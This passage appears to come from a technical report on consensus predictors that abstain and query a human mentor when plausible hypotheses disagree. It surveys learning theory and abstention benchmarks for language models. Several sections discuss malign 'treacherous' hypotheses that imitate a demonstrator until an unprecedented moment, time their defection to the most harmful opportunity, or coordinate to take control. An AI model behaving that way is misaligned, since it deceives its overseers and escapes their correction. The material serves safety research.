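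The obvious response is to extract the compact method from the treacherous model and use it to make honest predictions. Christiano considered this step the central problem. If it always worked, designers could simply use the shortest model and would not need a consensus rule.

Christiano's reply refutes the claim that a part is always simpler than the whole, but it doesn't show that honest models are longer. Neither Christiano nor Cohen could measure the difference, and Christiano claimed only to be more agnostic than Cohen. Ten extra bits would be tolerable and thirty would be ruinous, but both are negligible next to a trillion, so general arguments about simplicity are unlikely to settle a difference that small.

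Kosoy hoped to reduce the ratio by choosing a better prior. Her proposal gives every hypothesis a generous allowance of bits for connecting its laws of physics to the predictor's observations, the step where hypotheses about simulated universes save bits. Christiano had considered something similar and worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

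The same trade-off appears in a branch of learning theory unrelated to malign hypotheses. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced the KWIK framework, in which a learner may say "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever it answers.

A learner with a finite class of H hypotheses that make definite predictions can choose to answer only when all the surviving hypotheses agree. After each abstention, it learns the correct answer and eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is in the class, the learner abstains at most H − 1 times and makes no mistakes.

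Some hypothesis classes need every abstention the theory allows. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives an example in which the inputs are strings of n bits and each hypothesis labels one string "yes" and all the others "no". A learner that must never be wrong may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is over a million for n = 20. A learner allowed one mistake would predict "no" until it was wrong, which would identify the "yes" string. Exception hypotheses create the same difficulty, because each treats one situation differently from the rest.

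Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) reports an earlier result that a learner choosing among H hypotheses and allowed k mistakes needs only about (k + 1) × H^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For 531,441 hypotheses that make definite predictions, this comes to 1,458 abstentions with one mistake, 243 with two and 108 with three. A designer worried about malign hypotheses can't accept this trade-off, because one mistake may be all that such a hypothesis needs to do harm. Kosoy's rule achieves a similar reduction by tolerating only mistakes that malign hypotheses could not have caused.

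Zhang and Chaudhuri also examine the case where no hypothesis is exactly right and the best one is wrong on up to l inputs. They show that, for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes. In this case, a predictor may have to either keep abstaining forever or make some mistakes.

KWIK learning can also handle hypotheses that give probabilities. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a learner that must get within a chosen distance d of the true probabilities whenever it answers. With K hypotheses and a failure probability of f, it abstains on the order of (K/d²) × ln(K/f) times. For the travel agency's 531,441 hypotheses, with d = 0.1 and f = 1%, this is about a billion abstentions, which is far more than 487 but far fewer than 10⁵⁰.

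This learner eventually stops querying because it tolerates small errors, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator may query over any remaining disagreement. But an error of 0.1 could lead the predictor to take an action a tenth of the time when the demonstrator would never take it.

### Asking for help when the inputs never repeat

Bounds that depend on the number of hypotheses are of little use when that number is infinite. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach. For each input in a series, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who plays the same role as the demonstrator. The agent aims to have nearly the same chance as the mentor of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series.

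The first result shows that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over many guesses a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

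Suppose a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections have no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, which the construction permits, the chance of getting through all million steps is about one in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues' positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, and what the mentor does in one situation must be informative about similar ones. They call the second assumption local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

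*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defends this assumption with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would not be similar, and a good measure of distance would place them far apart. The agent only needs to detect when an input is far from those it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or how to construct the distance measure.

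An ordinary learner proposes an action, and the algorithm finds the nearest earlier query in which the mentor took that action. If that query is too far away, the agent asks the mentor. This also limits the harm a malign hypothesis could cause. A harmful proposal is carried out only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar case, and local generalization then implies that the action is nearly as safe as the mentor's choice. The algorithm's safety therefore depends heavily on how distance is measured.

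Under these assumptions, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as the series gets longer. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world that never resets.

The share of steps with a query can fall extremely slowly, however. In the 2025 bound for avoiding catastrophe, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe an input. The table gives the value of this term without the constants, which could raise or lower the bound.

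| Number of features | Share of queries over a million steps | Share of queries over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten features, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often, as the travel agency's imitator did. But for inputs as complicated as a medical record or a legal dispute, the guarantee would allow queries at nearly every step over any realistic period.

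Even a small total does not determine when the abstentions will happen. In the example with ε/δ = 8, the last eight queries might all come in the first week, or one at a time over ten years. The timing depends partly on when the malign hypotheses depart from the truth.

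## When hypotheses agree about an input never seen before

Data about one input can settle the answer for a very different one, so plausible hypotheses can agree about a case without precedent. The usefulness objection rests on the assumption that they disagree about such cases because past data have not yet ruled out either answer. How much the data can settle about new cases depends on which hypotheses the predictor starts with.

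The disagreement region of a hypothesis class (the set of hypotheses under consideration) is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses that still fit the data disagree. The simplest consensus predictor abstains inside this region and answers everywhere else. It ignores weights and treats every hypothesis that is still consistent with the data as part of the top set.

### One set of data, three hypothesis classes

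Suppose inputs are numbers and answers are yes or no. The predictor has seen that the answer was no at 0.3 and yes at 0.7. The next input is 50.

If every hypothesis is a single cut-off, with "no" below it and "yes" above it, the cut-off must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Every such cut-off gives "yes" at 50, so the predictor answers "yes".

Now suppose each hypothesis is an interval, with yes inside it and no outside. The intervals from 0.6 to 1 and from 0.6 to 100 both fit the data but disagree about 50, so the predictor abstains there. It can still answer no at −50, because any interval containing both −50 and 0.7, which is labeled yes, would also contain 0.3, which is labeled no.

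Finally, suppose that any function is allowed. For every unseen input, one function that fits the data gives yes and another gives no, so the predictor abstains on every new input, however much data it has.

| Hypothesis class | Answer at 0.5 | Answer at 50 | Answer at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-offs | Abstains | Yes | No |
| Intervals | Abstains | Abstains | No |
| All functions | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

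The input 50 is equally new in all three cases, so novelty alone does not make hypotheses disagree. Distance from the data does not either, since with single cut-offs the predictor answers at 50 but abstains at 0.5, which lies right between two known examples. Premise 2 of the objection therefore needs the further claim that the predictor's hypothesis class is flexible enough for its members to disagree on important new inputs.

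A designer can get more answers by choosing a narrower class, but those answers may be wrong if the class excludes the true rule. Suppose the number is a payment in thousands of pounds, and the question is whether the office manager has to sign for it. If payments above £10,000 go to the board instead, realizability fails because no single cut-off matches the rule. The cut-offs would then agree unanimously on the wrong answer for a £50,000 payment. At the other extreme, the universal class contains every computable function, so a predictor using it can cover new inputs only if the prior weight and the threshold exclude most of those functions.

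### Learning that is reliable and useful

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, gave an early formal account of learners that may reply "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong yes or no. A program that always replies "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning that with high probability it declines to answer only a small fraction of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

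Even when the rule is simple, a predictor that acts only on consensus may have to abstain many times. Suppose the manager approves a request only if it includes certain documents from a list of 20, and the predictor doesn't know which ones. Every request includes exactly ten of them. She requires all 20, so she refuses every request.

Each refusal shows only that she requires at least one of the ten missing documents. When a new combination arrives, she might require exactly the ten documents attached, which would also explain her earlier refusals, since each earlier request lacked at least one of these ten. The predictor therefore has to ask about all 184,756 combinations. By a standard bound, a learner allowed to be wrong 1% of the time would need only about 1,850 examples to meet that target with 99% confidence.

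*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites another such case, a 1990 result by Kivinen that perfectly reliable learning of rectangles takes an exponential number of examples, even when inputs are spread uniformly.

Rivest and Sloan avoid the difficulty by having a teacher break a complicated concept into parts. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax definition of a dependent, which combines seven yes-or-no facts about a person. One lesson covers "my child or my parent", another covers "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine the earlier ones. In each lesson, the teacher labels examples of that part only, and the learner keeps every formula that fits the labels.

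The lessons work because each one has few possible answers. Each lesson joins only two items with "and" or "or", so even the last has only about 650 candidate formulas, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions of seven facts. The learner also discards any example on which the surviving formulas for an earlier part disagree, so the learner's early uncertainty doesn't cause mistakes later.

The finished program answers when the surviving formulas for each part agree with one another. If the formulas for a part disagree, the program can identify that part, and the learner can ask the teacher for more help with only that part.

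The predictor can therefore answer with certainty on a new combination of facts, provided its parts are familiar. This supports the distinction between a new task and an unfamiliar input. But the method needs a teacher who already knows how to divide the concept, and there may be no such person for a task that nobody has done.

### How quickly coverage grows

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no predictor guaranteed never to be wrong can answer more inputs than one that answers everywhere outside the disagreement region. Inside that region, any answer would be wrong under at least one hypothesis that fits the data, and that hypothesis might be the true one.

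For a finite class of N hypotheses, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage after m examples ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, 10,000 examples guarantee coverage of 93%, and 100,000 guarantee 99.3%. After the first 10,000 examples, a learner that always answered would be wrong on at most about 0.1% of inputs, so eliminating those errors could mean abstaining on 7% of inputs. The gap arises because the ordinary error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, N, while the abstention bound grows with N itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, for some classes, the abstention bound's dependence on N is unavoidable.

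Infinite classes can do much better or much worse. Linear classifiers, for example, separate yes from no with a straight line, or with a flat surface when there are more than two features. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the share left unanswered shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of features. With two features and a million examples, this is about 4%, ignoring constants. The share falls quickly once m is large enough, but the exponent d² can make the required m very large. With three features, the same expression stays above 100% until m reaches about 25 trillion.

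The bad case uses the same linear classifiers with different inputs. All the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and a line between the arcs gives the true labels. Because of the bulge, another line can put any new point on the wrong side while still classifying every training point correctly. The predictor therefore abstains on every new input, however many examples it is trained on.

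An ordinary linear classifier would soon be right nearly all the time on these arcs. The new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Hypotheses can therefore disagree completely about inputs that aren't novel in the ordinary sense, just as they can all agree at x = 50.

### Certain answers about new sentences

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) applied the rule to language in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. Their program turns questions about US geography into database queries. Suppose it has learned from three phrases.

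| Phrase | Database terms |
|---|---|
| cities in Ohio | city, Ohio |
| cities in Iowa | city, Iowa |
| area of Iowa | area, Iowa |

Each hypothesis assigns database terms to individual words, and the meaning of a phrase is the sum of the terms for its words. Four hypotheses fit the data, because the term for "city" may come from either "cities" or "in", and the term for "area" from either "area" or "of".

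All four hypotheses agree about "area of Ohio", which is not in the training examples. The phrase equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa", and doing the same sum on the database terms gives area and Ohio, so the program doesn't need to determine which word carries which meaning. The hypotheses disagree about "cities of Ohio", even though every word in it appears in the training examples, because "in" may be the word that means city and "of" the word that means area.

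In the version that Khani and colleagues ran on real questions, the program answers a new sentence if and only if that sentence can be built by adding and subtracting training sentences in this way. Labeling a sentence that the program can already build from earlier ones adds nothing, and skipping such sentences halved the number of labeled examples needed to reach the same performance.

Comparing every consistent hypothesis would be slow, and if fractional assignments are allowed, there are infinitely many. Khani and colleagues prove that comparing two is enough, provided the second is drawn at random from a region around the first. If any hypotheses disagree about a sentence, those that match the first one's answer form a thin slice of the whole set, like a line on a sheet of paper. A random point on the sheet has no chance of landing on the line, so the second hypothesis will almost certainly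 give a different answer from the first.

This shortcut depends on the linear structure. It offers no protection against exception hypotheses, because two randomly chosen models that both lack the exception would agree.

The program was trained on 600 of the 880 questions in GeoQuery, a standard dataset, and tested on the other 280. It made no errors, with 70% recall on database terms and 59% on complete queries. The best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall, so about one in eleven of its answers was wrong. Khani and colleagues suggest having people answer the questions that their program doesn't.

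Their proof doesn't fully cover this result, because real English breaks the assumption that each word always contributes the same terms. "Largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, for example. They used pairs of words to handle such cases but acknowledge that their assumptions still didn't hold for the real data. About 165 correct answers with no mistakes are also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

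### When the new inputs come from somewhere else

Most coverage results assume that future inputs resemble past ones. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a set of workshop slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), explains why that is a poor assumption for long-term risks from AI. A predictor may be wrong on only 1% of inputs, but an adversary or an agent trying to maximize something could steer it towards that 1%.

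Goldwasser and colleagues allow the new inputs to come from anywhere. One of their examples is a program trained before 2019 to read lung scans and then used on patients with COVID-19. The learner receives labeled examples from the training distribution, P, and unlabeled examples from the test distribution, Q.

Their guarantee limits the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly and the share of inputs from P, the familiar distribution, on which it abstains. It sets no fixed limit on abstentions on test inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low abstention rate there is impossible in general, because the test distribution Q may be very different from P.

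A relative limit does hold:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + distance between P and Q.

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the learner abstains on 1% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.2, it abstains on at most 21% of test inputs. At a distance of 1, it could abstain on all of them.

That is a worst case, because the distance doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. If every training input lies between 0 and 1 and every test input lies near 50, the distance is 1, but a predictor that considers only single cut-offs still answers on every test input.

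The algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that matches the first on the training data but differs from it on many test inputs, and abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats the search until no such classifier in the class differs from the first on more than a small share of the remaining test inputs. Because it abstains only on parts of the disagreement region that contain many test inputs, it can still answer in cases such as the two arcs.

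In exchange, it can make some mistakes. For a linear classifier with nine features and a million examples of each kind, the theorem allows errors on up to about 7% of test inputs and abstention on up to just over 3% of familiar ones. A designer worried about malign hypotheses may find even one mistake unacceptable.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead assign a loss of 1 to each error and c to each abstention. Their method keeps the average loss below c times the distance between P and Q, plus a learning term that shrinks as data accumulate. With c = 0.05, a distance of 0.2 and the same nine features and million examples, the loss is at most about 0.01. The method chooses where to abstain by minimizing the worst loss that any hypothesis consistent with the data could produce. It is better suited to tasks where the harm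 from an error is known and limited, as it may be in sorting mail, than to tasks where a single error could be catastrophic.

#### Unusual inputs in a stream

A predictor in use usually receives its inputs one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of strange ones. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. If the learner is given the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance, its total penalty over T inputs grows only with the logarithm of T.

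Without that knowledge, the learner faces a harsher choice. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that for one very simple class, and for any number a between 0 and 1, some adversary can force an average of either T^a/32 mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 needless abstentions over T inputs. For a million inputs, that means at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions when a = 1/2, and at least 1/32 of a mistake or 500,000 needless abstentions when a = 0. A learner that must almost never be wrong may therefore have to abstain on half of the ordinary inputs.

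They also describe algorithms that keep both totals growing more slowly than T, so the shares of mistakes and needless abstentions both approach zero as the stream gets longer. But neither paper penalizes abstaining on strange inputs, which is the behavior the usefulness objection is about. A learner could meet these guarantees without ever answering a question unlike those it had seen before.

Computation is another obstacle. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that can reject individual inputs with cruder ones that can only accept or reject a whole test set. It proves that the cruder task is essentially no easier when the distributions can be anything. An efficient algorithm for either task, even with linear classifiers, would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The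 difficulty disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. Assumptions about the training data can also help. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for linear classifiers when the training data are Gaussian.

#### Stopping in the middle of a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of actions. A program learns from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and then has to act in another, where the same actions have different effects. It also sees which situations the expert passes through in the new environment, but not what the expert does in them. The program acts until a small group of alternative policies, all consistent with the demonstrations, first disagrees with its own policy, and then the expert takes over.

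They tested a simplified version on five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each. The third column shows the fraction by which handing over narrowed the gap between the expert and a program that never stops.

| Task | Change after training | Gap closed | Episodes with a handover in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
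| Freeway | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor power cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures are good evidence that disagreement can be a sign of trouble, but they don't show that the program is useful in the new environment, because the expert may have done most of the work there. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large change can make the program stop in nearly every episode.

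The experiments also show that agreement means little if the models are too similar to disagree. In BipedalWalker, alternatives trained to differ from the program in the new situations closed 51% of the gap, but near-copies of the program closed only 16%. In one version of Freeway, the expert had taken the same action throughout the demonstrations, and the near-copies never stopped the program. High coverage can therefore mean that the predictor is using too few hypotheses.

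### Predicting human answers

Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page from an online reference work, describes the problem using the example of a system that predicts how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. The designers want to use its predictions where they are reliable and collect the person's real answers everywhere else.

One option is active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, for example those it finds most ambiguous. But the most ambiguous questions may just be weird ones, whose answers reveal little about normal cases. Drawing the questions from a realistic source reduces this problem. A consensus predictor avoids it by requesting answers only to questions that have come up.

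KWIK learning, the other option, requires the system to be accurate whenever it answers. In Arbital's example, the learner consults 100 experts, at least one of which predicts well, and asks the person whenever the experts with good records give clearly different probabilities.

According to Arbital, it is hard to prove that acting only on consensus works for classes more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a family of linear predictors. Neither class obviously fits human judgment. A set of a hundred experts may not include one that predicts a person accurately in circumstances she has never faced. A class broad enough to include such an expert will probably also contain many others that match her past answers equally well but disagree about the new question.

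## Whether abstentions fall on the most consequential decisions

The universal class, which contains every program, has the most such rivals. For this class, we can work out roughly which new questions the hypotheses will disagree on, and the answer considerably strengthens the usefulness objection. The derivation is original to this report, but its central step comes from a proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024).

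### The truth with one exception

An exception hypothesis is the program that correctly predicts the demonstrator with an added clause, "except in situation S, where she does something else". If the clause takes c bits to write, the universal prior gives the exception hypothesis 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the correct program. As with Strict and Exception in the office, this ratio stays fixed until S occurs.

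Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied agents that learn to maximize a reward, which developers often restrain by keeping them close to an imitator of human behavior. An ordinary Bayesian imitator always leaves some probability on programs that match the human until some unprecedented event and then follow a different plan. They prove that an agent could therefore wait for such an event and then do something no human would do, while still counting as close to the imitator. They recommend the minimum rule, which stops these programs from causing that harm but still lets them cause abstention.

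Suppose the truth holds half of the posterior weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, as in the travel agency. An exception hypothesis then has a weight of 0.5 × 2⁻ᶜ. Because all the weights add up to one, the exception certainly enters the top set if its weight is at least 10⁻¹⁴, which is true when c is at most 45.5.

If the demonstrator is predictable, the truth and the exception hypothesis disagree completely when S arrives, so the predictor is certain to query. With these settings, it will query the first time it meets any situation that can be described together with a deviation in about 45 bits. This doesn't require a malign hypothesis, because a universal class contains all the exceptions, whether or not they serve anyone's aims.

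### Which situations are cheap to describe

The shortest way to specify a step is often to give its number. Writing "at step n" takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. That is about 29 bits for a typical step near the millionth and 40 bits near the billionth. If describing the deviation takes another five bits, nearly every one of the first billion steps has its own exception in the top set, and the predictor abstains at those steps regardless of how important the decision is.

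Later, a typical step number takes too many bits to describe for an exception at that step to count. Exceptions still count at moments with unusually short descriptions, such as step one trillion, the first request in a foreign currency or the first day the account is empty.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves a bound with the same pattern for the universal prior's weighted average, applied to a sequence that some program can compute. The probability that this average gives to a wrong symbol at step n is at most about 2^(2Km − K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n and Km is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence up to that point. The bound tightens as K(n) grows, which it does for most steps, but it stays loose at steps with short descriptions. The actual probability may be lower, but the bound can't be much tighter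 at such steps, because a hypothesis that differs from the truth only at step n by itself contributes about 2^(−K(n)) times the weight of the truth.

In practice, we will not run out of simple events that have never happened before. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They invite readers to compare the simplest new event of their second month of life with the simplest new event of the past month. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions, even with enormous datasets.

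Many consequential decisions are the first of a kind that can be described briefly, such as the first payment from the reserve account or the first vaccine against a disease. But the rule for abstaining doesn't take importance into account. The predictor would abstain just as readily on the first payment request whose amount reads the same backwards, because that also has a short description.

A whole new task can cause many more queries than a single new decision. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify "the first vaccine project" and five to specify a deviation. That leaves about 20 bits to say how many steps after the start the deviation comes, which is enough to pick out any of the first few thousand steps. The predictor could then query at each of these steps, even if they are all routine. So a new task made of familiar steps could still cause a lot of disagreement, because in a universal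 class with a very small α, the task's novelty gives every step inside it a short description.

All these figures depend on the programming language. If the code for "follow this program except when" takes 30 bits, only about 15 remain for the situation and the deviation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the relative lengths of programs depend on the language and that there is no clear standard for choosing one.

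Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent to leave unprecedented events to a human mentor. Their agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a chosen share β of its posterior weight. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models, and it can defer to the mentor. For any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β so that, with a probability as high as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers do not need to know how to specify the event.

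Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Unprecedented steps can make up a vanishing share of all steps, so a person may still have to take every unprecedented step of a given kind even when the agent rarely defers.

### After long training

The argument that the predictor would constantly abstain relies on α = 10⁻¹⁴, but a designer needs a value that small only if the truth might have very little weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest a long initial run of queries, which could allow a larger α. If the truth has half of the weight when the run ends, the designer can treat one-half as its new prior weight and choose α accordingly. The table shows what each choice would admit.

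| α | Guaranteed chance that the truth stays in the top set | Longest exception certain to enter | Most exceptions of that length or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 99.999999999998% | 45.5 bits | 50 trillion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.99998% | 22 bits | 5 million |
| 10⁻³ | 99.8% | 9 bits | 500 |

With α = 10⁻³, only exceptions that can be described in about nine bits or less are sure to count. After a million steps of training, specifying an ordinary step by its number takes about three times as many bits, so exceptions at ordinary steps are excluded. The thousands of exceptions inside a new task are excluded too, unless the task has an extraordinarily short description. As queries eliminate the remaining exceptions, the truth's weight can rise towards one, which admits exceptions up to one bit longer. Even so, if the demonstrator is predictable, exceptions of this kind can cause at most about 1,000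 queries over the predictor's lifetime.

Leaving out the longer exceptions does not make the predictor less safe as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, because that hypothesis can block an action on its own.

We can reasonably expect the true rule to do well against versions of it with exceptions, because the universal prior favors rules without exceptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with ravens. "All ravens are black" means that the share of non-black ravens is exactly zero. A prior that spreads its weight smoothly over every possible share gives no weight to exactly zero, so no number of black ravens can confirm the rule. The universal prior gives exact values some weight and favors simple ones such as zero and one.

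The exceptions can't outweigh the truth by number either. By Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, the values of 2⁻ᶜ for all possible clauses add up to at most one. The truth therefore has at least half of the combined weight of itself and its exceptions, even before queries have eliminated any of them.

Rivals that are not built on the truth are a bigger problem. Training shifts weight to the truth only from hypotheses that the training data contradict. If a malign hypothesis predicts just as well and is ten bits shorter, the truth ends training with about a thousandth of the weight, and α = 10⁻³ gives no guarantee. The dispute over ε/δ is about whether such hypotheses exist. In either case, the designer would see one hypothesis with most of the weight and would not know whether it was the true one.

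### The dispute over timing

When an ordinary hypothesis makes an exception to a general rule, the exception can fall wherever it is short to describe. A malign hypothesis would disagree selectively, so the abstentions it causes should fall on decisions that matter. Christiano and Cohen debated the consequences in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

Christiano imagined a list of all the opportunities for treachery, ranked by how much harm each would do. Suppose the operators will answer only a billion queries, and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses. Then the operators should expect to suffer at least as much harm as the billionth opportunity on the list would do. If they suffered less, some more harmful opportunity must have passed without a query, and one of the hypotheses made a mistake by not taking it.

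Christiano then refined the argument to allow for random queries. Suppose there are four malign hypotheses, the operators will answer two queries, and the four best opportunities would do 100, 60, 30 and 20 units of harm. With only two queries for four opportunities, at least one opportunity has no more than a one-half chance of being queried. A hypothesis that strikes then does at least 10 units of harm in expectation, which is half the harm of the smallest opportunity.

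Cohen replied that the malign hypotheses make their choices first and the predictor queries when one of them dissents, so the operators do not have to guess which moments are dangerous. In the small example, four hypotheses dissenting at four moments would produce four queries and no harm. On this account, queries come when they are needed and are rare, because each malign hypothesis dissents only once.

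Christiano called the argument "not totally formal" and said a step was missing, which was to show that no single hypothesis has much influence over when the predictor makes a query. That step fails under the consensus rule, because any one hypothesis in the top set can force a query. The argument works against a predictor with a fixed number of queries, but it is a problem for a consensus predictor only if people stop answering queries or raise α.

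Malign hypotheses might spread out their dissent until the operators lost patience. Cohen thought they would have no incentive to. A hypothesis that dissents is found out and gains nothing, while any benefit goes to the hypotheses that waited, so each would prefer that others dissent.

Other participants were less sure. One pointed out that the class also contains hypotheses that cooperate even when cooperating isn't rational for them. Another suggested that a malign hypothesis might prefer a different one taking control to the experiment being shut down. Cohen answered the first that hypotheses written specially to cooperate would need extra code, which would lower their prior weight. He answered the second that a world remade by one malign hypothesis would probably contain very little that another valued. Cohen also preferred to judge the method by the long-run percentage of steps with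 a query, so a late attempt to take control that was still caught could count as a success.

Cohen's reply is convincing about safety, but if queries come at the best moments for treachery, the predictor abstains on the decisions with the most at stake, which makes it less useful. It is less clear how often this would happen. A competent malign hypothesis that expects any dissent to trigger a query does best to "admit defeat", in Cohen's phrase, or to keep predicting accurately in the hope that α will rise, and neither causes abstentions. Most abstentions would then come from non-strategic exceptions, which fall on moments that are simple to describe, whether or not they are important.

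### Abstention in current language models

Researchers have measured how well language models abstain on unanswerable or unfamiliar questions. The results are only indirect evidence about the consensus rule, which compares weighted hypotheses, whereas each language model is a single model that has to turn its own uncertainty into a refusal or a request for more information.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some contained a false premise, and some left out information. The researchers made standard mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the context and keeping only the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and on a sample it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

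The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

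Models did not reliably abstain more where they made more errors. The more accurate models tended to abstain more appropriately on mathematics problems with missing context, but less appropriately on questions whose answers had changed since their training data ended. Those questions are the benchmark's closest match to a world that has changed since training. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

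Two later papers suggest that part of the problem is that models detect uncertainty but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models often fail to abstain when it is not. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models tended to abstain worse than versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models identified the missing information early, but their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

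These results do not show that a consensus predictor would abstain too little. One question in *AbstentionBench* asks how much medicine to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Any good vet would ask for the weight. If every hypothesis about the vet predicts that she would ask, a consensus predictor asks the owner without querying the vet. The benchmark counts this as abstention, but for the predictor it is an ordinary action.

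*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures more directly whether a model abstains on the right inputs. It compares a classifier with an ideal version that gives the same answers but abstains on its errors first. If the classifier is right on 80% of inputs, the ideal version can answer 80% of them with no errors. At 90% coverage, meaning it answers 90% of inputs, it would be right on 89% of those it answers. A classifier that abstained at random would be right on 80% at any coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between the ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy at a given coverage.

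Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: unpredictable data, a model too simple for the task, errors in ranking inputs by reliability, small samples, and other factors, including changes in the inputs. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, does little to close the gap if it keeps the inputs in the same order. For example, changing every 90% to 70% leaves the same inputs ranked lowest. Methods that combine diverse models do better, which is encouraging for a rule based on agreement. But changes in the inputs add to the gap, so a model that abstains well on familiar cases may not do so on new ones.

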